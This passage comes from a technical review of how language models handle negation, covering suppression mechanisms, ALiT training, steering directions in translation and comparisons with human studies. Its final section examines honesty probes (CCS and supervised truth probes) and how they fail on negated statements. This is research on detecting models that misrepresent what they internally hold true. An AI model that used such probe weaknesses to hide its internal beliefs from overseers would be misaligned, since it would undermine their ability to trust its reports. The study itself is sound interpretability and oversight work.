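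- For the category subspace, the questions ask for different kinds of answer, such as a city and a sport. The swap should make the model favour sports in general, without favouring the particular sport that answers the second question.

On new questions, swaps in the candidate subspaces moved Gemma 3-12B's preference 32% to 38% of the way to the other answer. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Swaps in the category subspace moved the preference between categories by 74%, though with a wide margin of error, and barely affected the choice between two answers in the same category.

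Yoon and colleagues trained the subspaces only on affirmative questions, then kept them fixed and compared each question with its negated version. The part of the vector in the category subspace stayed largely the same, which fits the finding that models usually name another city in place of Madrid. The part in the candidate subspace changed, and within each category it tended to move in a similar direction regardless of the original answer. Pushing the vector further in that direction made the model more likely to give the answer it most often gives to negated questions of that type.

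If the model used "Madrid" to decide what to exclude, the direction should depend on the original answer, since "Paris" is a good alternative for Spain but the wrong one for France. The similarity therefore suggests that the model applies much the same shift to every capital. Yoon and colleagues note, however, that similar coordinates don't prove that the category information still has the same effect on the output after negation.

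### Few alternatives and many

The two accounts seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a representation of "not Y" that promotes suitable answers, and Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression together with a fixed favourite. The second account corresponds to a third formula:

$$\ell(t) = \ell_X(t) - c\,\mathbb{I}[t \text{ is the original answer}] + b_X(t)$$

The bonus $b_X$ depends on the category but not on the answer the question excludes. Suppose the right capital starts with a logit of 10 and any other capital with 6, suppression subtracts 5 from the right capital's logit, and "Paris" gets a bonus of 3. For Spain, "Madrid" falls to 5 and "Paris" rises to 9, so the model gives a correct answer. For France, "Paris" ends at $10 - 5 + 3 = 8$ and the other capitals stay at 6, so the model wrongly answers "Paris".

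Part of the conflict arises because the questions leave different numbers of alternatives. Something that is not a gas is almost certainly a solid or a liquid, so a vector for "not a gas" can usefully point to one of them. "Not Madrid" leaves thousands of cities, and nothing about Madrid singles out one of them as its counterpart. A model that has to name a city needs some other basis for choosing, such as a standing preference for Paris.

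The same process could even produce both. If the model promotes a prominent member of the category, the result will look like a constructed complement when the category has only two or three members. "Solid" might be its default answer to any negated question about states of matter. Changing Y would settle this. After "not a solid", a constructed representation should promote "liquid" or "gas", but a fixed default would still be "solid". Zhou and colleagues report no systematic comparison of this kind, so their examples are compatible with either explanation. The features that promote "plastic" or "Windows" are harder to explain as general defaults, because these words fit the specific property negated in the prompt.

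Most of the remaining conflict comes from how the two groups measure suppression. Yoon and colleagues compare each negated question with its affirmative version, so they can detect a head that has stopped promoting "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues count suppression in the attention outputs only when a head actively pushes a word down. Their figure of 30% is therefore compatible with a much larger role for suppression if the term also covers heads that stop promoting a word. The two groups also studied different models, so the balance between the mechanisms may really differ across models.

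### Comparison with people

The number of alternatives also affects how people process negation. Orenes, Beltrán and Santamaría (2014), summarised in *Latest discovery*, showed people a red, a green, a yellow and a blue figure and told them "the figure is not red". People tended to look at the green figure if they knew that the answer had to be red or green, but at the red one if they knew that it could be any of the four.

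But people can also favour one alternative among many if it is prominent enough. Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023), in *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, had German speakers read sentences such as "There is an apple" or "There is no apple" and then decide whether a string of letters was a word. The string could be a plausible alternative, such as "pear", or a related but implausible one, such as "seed". The researchers expected negation to favour "pear" relative to "seed". The effect just missed statistical significance with 240 participants, but it was significant in a second experiment with 540, which used only the nouns with the most popular alternatives. It averaged about 10 milliseconds across all the experiments.

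"Pear", like the model's "Paris", is a prominent candidate. But Capuano and colleagues chose the alternatives from people's completions of sentences like "This is not an apple, it's", so "pear" is an alternative to apples in particular. Gemma instead tends to promote the same city for every country.

Research on adjectives tests more directly whether the brain weakens the denied meaning or replaces it. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) had 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good" and rate them by moving a mouse along a scale from "bad" to "good". About half a second after the adjective in a negated phrase appeared, the cursor moved towards the adjective's own side of the scale. From 0.7 seconds it moved towards the opposite side, but on average it did not go as far for "not good"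 as for "bad".

In a second experiment, Zuanazzi and colleagues measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 26 people. They trained a classifier on affirmative phrases to distinguish adjectives like "good" from their opposites, then applied it to negated phrases. The classifier still tended to group "not good" with "good", whereas it should have grouped it with "bad" if negation inverted the meaning. In a related analysis, it was less accurate for negated phrases than for affirmative ones, though the difference was significant only between 130 and 190 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. The researchers conclude that negation weakens the adjective's representation, possibly through a general system for inhibition.

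Zhou and colleagues cite this study in support of construction, but its findings are, if anything, closer to the weakened retrieval that Yoon and colleagues describe. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) point out in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that the brain's responses to "good" would be similar across phrases simply because the reader sees the same word. They add that it is still unclear whether the weakening makes "not good" mean something different from "bad". The study also tested only contraries, which are adjective pairs that allow a middle ground. Zuanazzi and colleagues accept that pairs without one, like "dead" and "alive", might give different results.

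Yoon and colleagues contrast models with people, who on the classical account first represent the affirmative content and then use it to determine what to exclude. The mouse movements fit this order, but the early weakening in the brain suggests that people start applying "not" before they have fully processed the adjective. Models and people differ more clearly in the result than in the order of steps. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use that knowledge to avoid saying "Paris". In Gemma, negation weakens the retrieval of the capital, which also weakens the information the model would need to exclude it.

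### Why the correction falls short

When a model repeats "Madrid", these mechanisms might be inactive or too weak. Yoon and colleagues compared successes and failures on 400 factual questions, each with up to four forms of negation. They measured the share of attention that head 13 in layer 31 gives to the words that determine the original answer, such as "Spain".

| Outcome | Attention to "Spain", affirmative (%) | Attention to "Spain", negated (%) |
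|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | 36.3 | 8.6 |
| The model repeats its answer | 38.1 | 17.2 |

The head responds to the negation in both cases, but in failures it keeps twice as much attention on "Spain". For 150 of the questions, the model changed its answer with some negation cues and repeated it with others. Within these questions, attention to "Spain" under negation was 16.2% in failures and 8.5% in successes, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the gap.

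The head's remaining attention is a good indicator of failure, but the next experiment suggests that it is only a minor cause. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which the model repeated its answer and strengthened the changes that negation normally produces. When they removed everything that five retrieval heads read from words such as "Spain", the model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Removing what the heads read may have had little effect because other heads retrieve the same answer, or because the information had already reached the final position in earlier layers.

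The neuron results are better evidence that the correction is too weak, since strengthening it changed the answer in about four out of ten cases. In the three other models, the combined intervention left 54% to 67% of the repeated answers unchanged, so many failures must have some further cause.

Models are also more likely to repeat answers that they are confident of, but the retrieval heads don't explain this. If they did, we might expect them to support the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues tested this by removing what these heads read from "Spain" on the affirmative question and measuring how far the log-probability of "Madrid" fell. In Gemma 3-12B, it fell by 0.084 in successes and 0.047 in failures, a difference within the margin of error. None of the four models showed stronger support in failures, and the smallest showed significantly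 weaker support.

Zhou and colleagues blame failures on competition from shortcut heads, which promote "frog" because the prompt mentions amphibians. This overlaps with Yoon and colleagues' diagnosis, since a head that still reads "Spain" and promotes "Madrid" despite the negation behaves much like a shortcut head. The studies differ mainly in the scale of their interventions. Zhou and colleagues switched off every head from a chosen layer onwards, while Yoon and colleagues blocked one source of information for five heads. The larger intervention helped more, but the two studies used different models and prompts. If many heads each add a little support for the original answer, blocking five of them would make little difference.

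### Training a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues' method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the shift that "not" produces. It trains the model to match logits in which some alternative must lead by a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the original answer's lead on the affirmative question.

Suppose that "Madrid" has a logit of 10 on the affirmative question and "Paris" has 6. With "not", they become 8 and 7. The negation has moved both in the right direction, but "Madrid" is still ahead. Multiplying the change by $\beta$ gives

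$$\text{Madrid: } 10 - 2\beta \qquad \text{Paris: } 6 + \beta$$

The original lead was 4, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ "Paris" has to win by at least 2:

$$(6 + \beta) - (10 - 2\beta) = 3\beta - 4 \ge 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \ge 2$$

The method uses the smallest value that works, so it doubles the change. The target logits are 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris", which makes "Paris" about seven times as probable as "Madrid".

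Now suppose the model was more confident, with "Madrid" at 14 on the affirmative question and 12 on the negated one, and the same values for "Paris" as before. The original lead is 8, so "Paris" has to win by 4. This requires $\beta = 4$, although "not" has the same effect on the logits as in the first case. Yoon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their experiments, which gives $\beta \approx 2.7$ in the first example. If the change produced by "not" doesn't favour any alternative, exaggerating it can't help, and the method leaves the logits of the negated question unchanged.

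The method needs no list of correct answers, because the alternative comes from the model's own response to "not". Yoon and colleagues compared it with three standard methods, using the same questions from PopQA:

- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative, here the answer to another question of the same type.
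- Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer that alternative to the original answer.

All four methods also penalized changes to the model's predictions on affirmative questions. In the table, "right category" is the percentage of changed answers that were of the right kind, such as a city. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category, so a model that always output "Paris" would score zero. The first three columns of figures are for new PopQA questions, and the last three are for the other five datasets.

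| Method | Changed (%) | Right category (%) | Diversity (%) | Changed, other (%) | Right category, other (%) | Diversity, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.9 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
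| Preference optimisation | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Unlikelihood training and preference optimisation almost always stop the model from repeating itself, but about half of the new answers are of the wrong kind. On the other five datasets, the share of questions that get a new answer of the right kind (the product of the two rates) rises from 45% before training to 83% with ALiT, 86% with supervised fine-tuning, and about 52% with either unlikelihood training or preference optimisation.

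Supervised fine-tuning does well on this measure because the model learns to give nearly the same answer every time. On PopQA, the most common answer in a category makes up 92% of the answers. This is probably because Yoon and colleagues picked each alternative in the training data at random from the different answers to other questions of the same type. The model could therefore learn which answers are possible for that type, but not which one suits a particular question. Small differences in probability then decide its top answer, which can easily be the same every time.

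A model trained in this way does badly when it has to avoid its favourite answer. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%, but raised it from 53% to 95% in all other cases. ALiT raised the share in both groups, to 40% and 67%. No mixture of the two groups could produce ALiT's overall rates of 97% and 85%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. ALiT also left a gap between the groups, as expected, since it amplifies the model's existing shift, including its preference for a favourite answer.

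## Directions and sparse features that carry negation

ALiT strengthens a model's response to "not" by changing its weights, whereas steering with a negation direction needs no training. If adding the direction makes a model treat an affirmative sentence as negated, and subtracting it makes the model treat a negated sentence as affirmative, then the model can represent negation separately from the content it negates.

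### Steering a translation

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on translation, a task in which models rarely get polarity wrong. They had GPT-5.4-mini write 350 minimal pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". So that the pairs would differ only in the cue, the English sentences all contain a form of "be" or a word like "will", since negating "She runs" would also require "does". In each language, they used 150 pairs to compute the direction, 100 to choose the settings and 100 for the final test. No predicate (the verb or adjective after the cue) appeared in more than one group.

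The negation direction for layer $l$ and position $p$ is the average difference

$$d_{l,p} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h^{\text{neg}}_{l,p,i} - h^{\text{pos}}_{l,p,i}\right)$$

The researchers tried two positions, the first token of the predicate ("finish") and the last token of the sentence. The predicate worked best in all six models, at a layer about a third of the way through the network. They then changed the vector at every token $t$ of the sentence to be translated:

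$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ should add negation and a negative one should remove it. They tried sizes of 2, 4 and 6, and left the instruction and the translation itself untouched. A steered translation counted as a successful flip only if it met four conditions:

- It had the intended polarity, the opposite of the source sentence's.
- It was in the requested language.
- It was between 2 and 200 words long and not highly repetitive.
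- Its wording stayed close to the model's ordinary translation of the other sentence in the pair.

They left out sentences whose polarity the model failed to preserve without steering. Human annotators who checked the output of Gemma 3-4B agreed with this automatic scoring in 96.5% of cases. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which steering added or removed negation, by source language.

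| Model | Added, English | Added, Vietnamese | Added, French | Added, Chinese | Removed, English | Removed, Vietnamese | Removed, French | Removed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-1B | 86.9 | 65.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
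| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 97.0 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 94.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

Random directions of the same length typically added negation in none of the sentences and removed it in at most 8%. The additions are more convincing evidence than the removals, since a random disturbance can evidently make a model drop a "not".

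CLIP's text encoder also has a negation direction. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives it from a linear classifier and uses it for steering.

### One direction for several languages

The four languages express negation differently. French usually puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, while Vietnamese puts a single word, "không", before it. If each language had its own representation of negation, a direction computed from English sentences should have little effect on French sentences.

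The English direction added negation to 48–100% of sentences and removed it from 77–99%, depending on the model and which of the four languages the sentences were in. Averaged over all pairs of different languages, the success rate for each operation was about 80% or more in every model. The French direction was the least reliable. It added negation to only 45–81% of Vietnamese sentences, and in Llama it removed negation from only 43% of English sentences.

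The directions are only partly similar, with cosine similarities from 0.48 to 0.82, so one language's direction accounts for 23% to 67% of the squared length of another's. Transfer can still work well because the steering is strong. At $\alpha = 4$, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to the Chinese one moves the vector along the Chinese direction by about 1.9 times the average Chinese difference ($4 \times 0.48$), assuming the two have equal length. The high flip rates show that the languages share enough of the representation to control polarity, but they make the shared part look larger than it is.

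Nguyen and colleagues corrected the cosines for an outlier in the Gemma models. In the 4B and 12B versions, one of the thousands of coordinates in each direction accounted for 84–93% of its squared length, which raised the average cosine to about 0.96. Setting this coordinate to zero lowered the average to 0.64 and 0.67 but barely changed the flip rates, so it has little to do with negation. A similar outlier could have inflated the cosine of 0.853 that Yoon and colleagues found between questions in Gemma 3-12B, although they measured a different layer and position.

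The English direction also worked for Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose the settings. In the three models tested, it added negation in 86–100% of sentences and removed it in 88–99%.

A further test used 216 longer sentences from an existing translation dataset, such as "Schneider testified via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland", along with versions of opposite polarity. Here the researchers steered only the words of the main clause. In Gemma 3-4B, steering with the English direction added negation in 91–95% of sentences and removed it in at least 99%. Steering was less reliable in Llama, where it added negation in 58–86% of sentences and removed it in 65–95%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the language model used to score the flips was more lenient than human annotators. In a check of 1,728 Gemma outputs, it accepted 106 that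 the annotators rejected and rejected only 3 that they accepted.

### "Unwilling" and "rarely"

Models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence into English without using "not", as in "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" and "Colleagues rarely order takeout". The automatic check searched only for explicit negation words, so it classified these translations as having lost their negation and excluded them from the flip rates.

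Nguyen and colleagues found 44 such cases by hand, and subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them. "Unwilling to participate" became "want to participate", and "rarely" became "often". The intervention therefore does more than delete the word "not" from the output.

The Chinese sentences contain an explicit cue, "不", and literally mean "not willing" and "not often". The steering acted on the Chinese words, before the model had chosen an English expression. The reversals therefore show that "unwilling" in the translation depended on the representation of "不" in the source. They don't show that a model reading the English word "unwilling" represents it in the same way, and the study leaves negation by affix to future work.

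### Three sparse features

A negation direction is an average over many sentences and may mix several things that tend to accompany "not". To look for something more specific, Nguyen and colleagues used publicly available sparse autoencoders for three of the models. They ranked features by how much more active they were at the predicate in negated English sentences than in affirmative ones. They then steered with each of the top ten features separately, in the few layers where steering with all ten together had worked, and kept the most effective feature for each model.

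| Model | Layer | Most common places of activity in 150 negated English sentences | Additions (%) | Removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 4 | "not" (132), "the" (23), "cannot" (18) | 91–97 | 91–96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | "not" (132), full stop (107), "the" (37) | 93–99 | 94–98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13 | full stop (83), "the" (19), "read" (5) | 72–90 | 57–92 |

The ranges cover the four main languages. In Gemma and Qwen, a single feature chosen using only English controls polarity about as well as the full direction. These features respond to negation across many subjects, unlike the MLP features that promote alternatives such as "Windows".

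Gemma's feature mainly detects negation cues. It was active on "not" or "cannot" in all 150 negated English sentences and on "pas" in all 150 French ones. It was also sometimes active on words that stand where a cue would. In affirmative Chinese sentences, it was active 41 times on "很" ("very"), which often comes before an adjective, where "不" ("not") would go. Qwen's feature was active on the cues and on what follows them.

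Llama's feature was mostly active after the cue, on predicates such as "read" and "easy" and on the final full stop. Activity on negated words is consistent with the model marking scope, but a feature that stayed active from "not" until the end of the clause, or for a few words after any "not", would produce the same pattern. This is because every sentence in the dataset has a single clause, so nearly every word after "not" is in its scope.

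The full stops count against the scope interpretation, because "not" doesn't negate a full stop. In French, the feature was most often active on "pas", which is a negation cue. To tell whether the feature tracks scope, clauses or distance, one could measure it in sentences such as "I'm not going anywhere but my brother will leave", and in sentences where "not" applies to a clause other than the one it appears in.

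The selection method is another reason for caution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that features chosen by comparing two groups of texts may track superficial cues that distinguish the groups. This is close to what the Gemma feature does. The steering tests show that the model responds to the feature, but not that the feature represents the logical operation of negation.

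The steering also probably pushed each feature far beyond its usual range. The researchers scaled each feature's direction to four times the length of the full negation direction, but a single feature presumably accounts for only part of the difference that "not" makes.

### Earlier evidence of weak sharing

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for sparse features that serve the same grammatical purpose in several languages. They studied 23 languages in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which was built to be multilingual. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer and picked the 32 features that most influenced the probe. The overlap in these features between languages reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that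 inflect for gender.

The results were poorer for negation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the overlap that the earlier study found for negation as weak. Brinkmann and colleagues mention negation only briefly, as an exception to the general agreement between their two models.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that the earlier study did not test what the negation features do. Its steering experiments covered tense, gender and number. It also did not examine directions computed from whole vectors.

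The measure of overlap is a further reason why the two results can both be right. If two languages share $k$ of their top 32 features, the overlap is

$$\frac{k}{64-k}$$

An overlap of 50% requires about 21 shared features. If two languages shared one powerful negation feature and no others, the overlap would be 1/63, or less than 2%, even though steering with that feature might flip polarity in both languages.

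The lower overlap for negation may also be partly due to the autoencoders, which Brinkmann and colleagues trained mostly on English text. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English weakly represent what languages have in common, or don't represent it at all. But Brinkmann and colleagues found considerable overlap for gender and number with the same autoencoders they used for negation, so the training text alone can't explain the difference.

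Nguyen and colleagues picked the three successful features for their effect on English, so these features don't show that sharing across languages is typical. The paper also cites related work in which most features active in several languages lacked a corresponding causal effect in at least one of them.

### Negation with invented words

In the 2026 workshop paper *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study negation as a logical operation. They first tested GPT-2 Small, which performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks and seemed to rely on which words were present, regardless of order. They concluded that such small models don't encode logical negation.

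Near-random accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a model can respond to negation without being accurate. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* uses sentences about capitals to show that GPT-2 does respond to "not", though this response may fall well short of a logical operation.

Tariq and colleagues tested the much larger Gemma-2-27B with invented words, so that the model could not rely on learned facts about real things. They could reverse its logical conclusion using a small set of features in layer 10. These features were active on "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", which suggests that they respond to more than a particular word. Their activity on "un-" is also more direct evidence about affixes than the "unwilling" translations. Switching off features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%, so much of the signal must come from elsewhere.

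"Fail" and many words with "un-" are unpleasant as well as negative in meaning. Using invented nouns and verbs doesn't remove this association, so a feature that is active on all four could partly reflect an unpleasant tone.

### Negation and sentiment

Sentiment is separate from polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), although the two often coincide. "The film is not bad" is negated but fairly favourable, and "The film is terrible" is affirmative but unfavourable. Truth, which honesty probes are meant to detect, is separate from both.

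Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that a single direction mostly captures sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Models also collect information about sentiment at names, punctuation and other tokens that have no sentiment of their own. The full stops on which the Qwen and Llama features are active may similarly collect information about negation.

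Later work suggests that a single scale may be too simple. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not fully capture sentiment. *Negative Before Positive* reports that models process bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late layers.

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) compared two ways of turning a favourable sentence into an unfavourable one. In one version, the model completed "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", and the right answer was "bad". In the other, the prompt ended with "This movie is not", so the right answer was "good". They measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 contributed to the right answer, using about 200 pairs of adjectives for each type of prompt.

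The heads that helped with one prompt mostly hindered the other. Head 5 in layer 7 carries information from the label "Negative" to the final position and promotes "bad". This is right for the first prompt but leads to "not bad" in the second. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 attend to "good" and promote repeating it, which is wrong in the first prompt and right in the second. The researchers found similar patterns in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B.

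They also had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from film reviews while multiplying what head 5 reads from the label by increasing amounts. As the multiplier grew, the share of rewrites that reversed the sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the wording stayed about as close to the original.

So a model can make a sentence unfavourable without using its mechanism for "not", and the mechanism that replaces "good" with "bad" interferes when "not" is present. The comparison is less informative about how the model processes negation, because the prompt already supplies the "not" and the right answer only requires copying a word from earlier in the text. Copying heads were therefore bound to help.

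The negation directions from the translation study may contain some sentiment, since negating sentences such as "He is happy with the price" also makes them less favourable. But sentiment alone can't explain the flips, because a push towards negative sentiment shouldn't turn "Schneider testified" into "Schneider did not testify". A cleaner test would compare "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". A pure negation direction should separate the phrases with "not" from those without, while a direction for the sentiment of the whole phrase should group "not good" with "bad".

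### Control and reliance

Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to flip polarity. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, because steering creates conditions that no real sentence does. In these models, the vector for a word before "not" can't contain information about the "not", but steering changes the vector for every word in the source sentence or clause. It also uses two to six times the average difference $d$ between negated and affirmative vectors. If a negated sentence's vector is roughly $h_{\text{pos}} + d$, then subtracting $4d$ leaves $h_{\text{pos}} - 3d$, which overshoots the affirmative vector by three times the normal distance between the two.

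Nguyen and colleagues report how the results on English sentences vary with the strength at the layers where they found the three features. All figures for additions and removals are percentages.

| Model | Layer | Added, strength 2 | Added, strength 4 | Added, strength 6 | Removed, strength 2 | Removed, strength 4 | Removed, strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 4 | 9.2 | 96.9 | 67.3 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
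| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13 | 62.2 | 89.8 | 61.2 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 74.0 |

Adding twice the average difference in layer 4 of Gemma produced negation in only 9% of sentences. If ordinary negation depended only on how far words such as "finish" move along this direction, this shift should have been more than enough. A possible explanation is that a real negated sentence also contains the word "not", whose vector the model can use as it translates. The feature found in the same layer fits this explanation because it is active mainly on the negation cue.

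The probes that Nguyen and colleagues trained call for similar caution, because they could read polarity with perfect accuracy in the middle layers, and across many more layers than those where steering worked best. By the later layers, the model may already have moved the information it needs to other positions, leaving a trace that a probe can read but that no longer affects the translation.

The single subtraction at the final position by Yoon and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model relies on the direction. It restored the original answer in up to about half of cases in Gemma 3-12B, so that model seems to depend partly on the direction. It had much less effect in Qwen3.5-9B, although steering flips the polarity of that model's translations more than 90% of the time. The tasks and positions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows that a high flip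 rate is weak evidence of what a model normally uses.

A fairer test in translation would remove exactly the signal that is there. For each word of a negated sentence, one could set the component along the direction to its average value in affirmative sentences:

$$h' = h - \left[(h - \mu_{\text{pos}})\cdot \hat d\,\right]\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the negation direction scaled to length 1, and $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ is the average affirmative vector. If the translation then lost its "not", the direction would be necessary for the negation; otherwise, the rest of the vector would be enough. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only translation, so it remains open whether adding their direction to "What is the capital of Spain?" would stop a model from answering "Madrid".

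## Negation and truth: what honesty probes read

A negation direction separates negated sentences from affirmative ones, whether or not they are true. Researchers who study honesty look instead for a truth direction that would separate true statements from false ones. If a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia while its internal vectors represent this as false, a probe that reads the truth direction could detect the mismatch. Negation is a hard test for such a probe because "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves almost all of its words unchanged.

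### Searching for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what a model internally represents as true, as distinct from what it outputs. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to make errors they can't spot. But both may represent the truth internally, because it is useful for prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed one way this could happen. They built a one-layer transformer that developed a truth direction when true statements in its training text tended to appear alongside other true statements, because tracking whether the text had been accurate so far helped it predict the rest.

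Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed no examples labelled true or false, so they relied on the logic of negation. They answered each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gave a contrast pair in which exactly one text is true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p_+$ and $p_-$, training minimises

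$$L = \left[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right]^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

However, a probe that only checks whether a text ends in "Yes" also has a loss of zero. To keep the probe from relying on the ending, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer.

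Their most relevant result for honesty came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's vectors rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore used information that the misleading examples had not changed. On GPT-J, the only model tested that simply continues text, CCS reached 61.7%.

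### Two failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS on LLaMA 30B using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The minimum possible score is 50%, because the scoring uses whichever labelling of the probe's two answers is more accurate. The probe at the last layer had learned to detect "not". It gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true.

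Subtracting the averages should have hidden the difference between the two groups. But the probe that produced these figures had a hidden layer, so it may have used other differences, such as how the coordinates vary together. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects more generally that even if the subtraction removes the trace of "not", the most prominent remaining feature may be something other than knowledge.

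Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on labelled statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects. The table gives the accuracy of such probes on statements about science. The probes in the first two columns of results were trained only on affirmative statements about other subjects. For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

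| Layer (of 60) | Affirmative statements (%) | Negated statements (%) | Negated, after training with some negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Random guessing on the negated statements would score about 50%, so the lower scores mean that the probes tended to label true statements false and false ones true. The inversion was only partial, since a probe whose output didn't change when "not" was added would have scored about 18%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in general.

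Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, investigated what probes read using simpler data. They wrote uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", along with negated versions, and studied three sizes of LLaMA-2. One possibility was that probes read the probability of the text. For affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability the largest model assigned to the statement. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that read how probable a statement was would therefore do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones.

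They tested this suspicion by training probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability can't account for everything that good truth probes detect. Marks and Tegmark suggested another candidate, which they called "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether a sentence says Paris is in France or says it is not.

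### Why a probe inverts

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space in several models. A general truth direction separates them whether they are affirmative or negated, while a polarity-dependent truth direction separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

A toy model shows how this leads to inversion. Let $T$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $P$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the model represents each statement by the vector

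$$h = (aT,\; bTP)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that give the strength of the two signals. The product $TP$ has a simple meaning, which is whether the statement would be true without its "not". "Paris is not in France" is false, but its $TP$ is +1 because Paris is in France.

Now fit a probe to affirmative statements by subtracting the average false vector from the average true one. All true affirmative statements have the vector $(a, b)$ and all false ones have $(-a, -b)$, so the probe's direction is proportional to $w = (a, b)$. It gives any statement the score

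$$w \cdot h = a^2 T + b^2 TP$$

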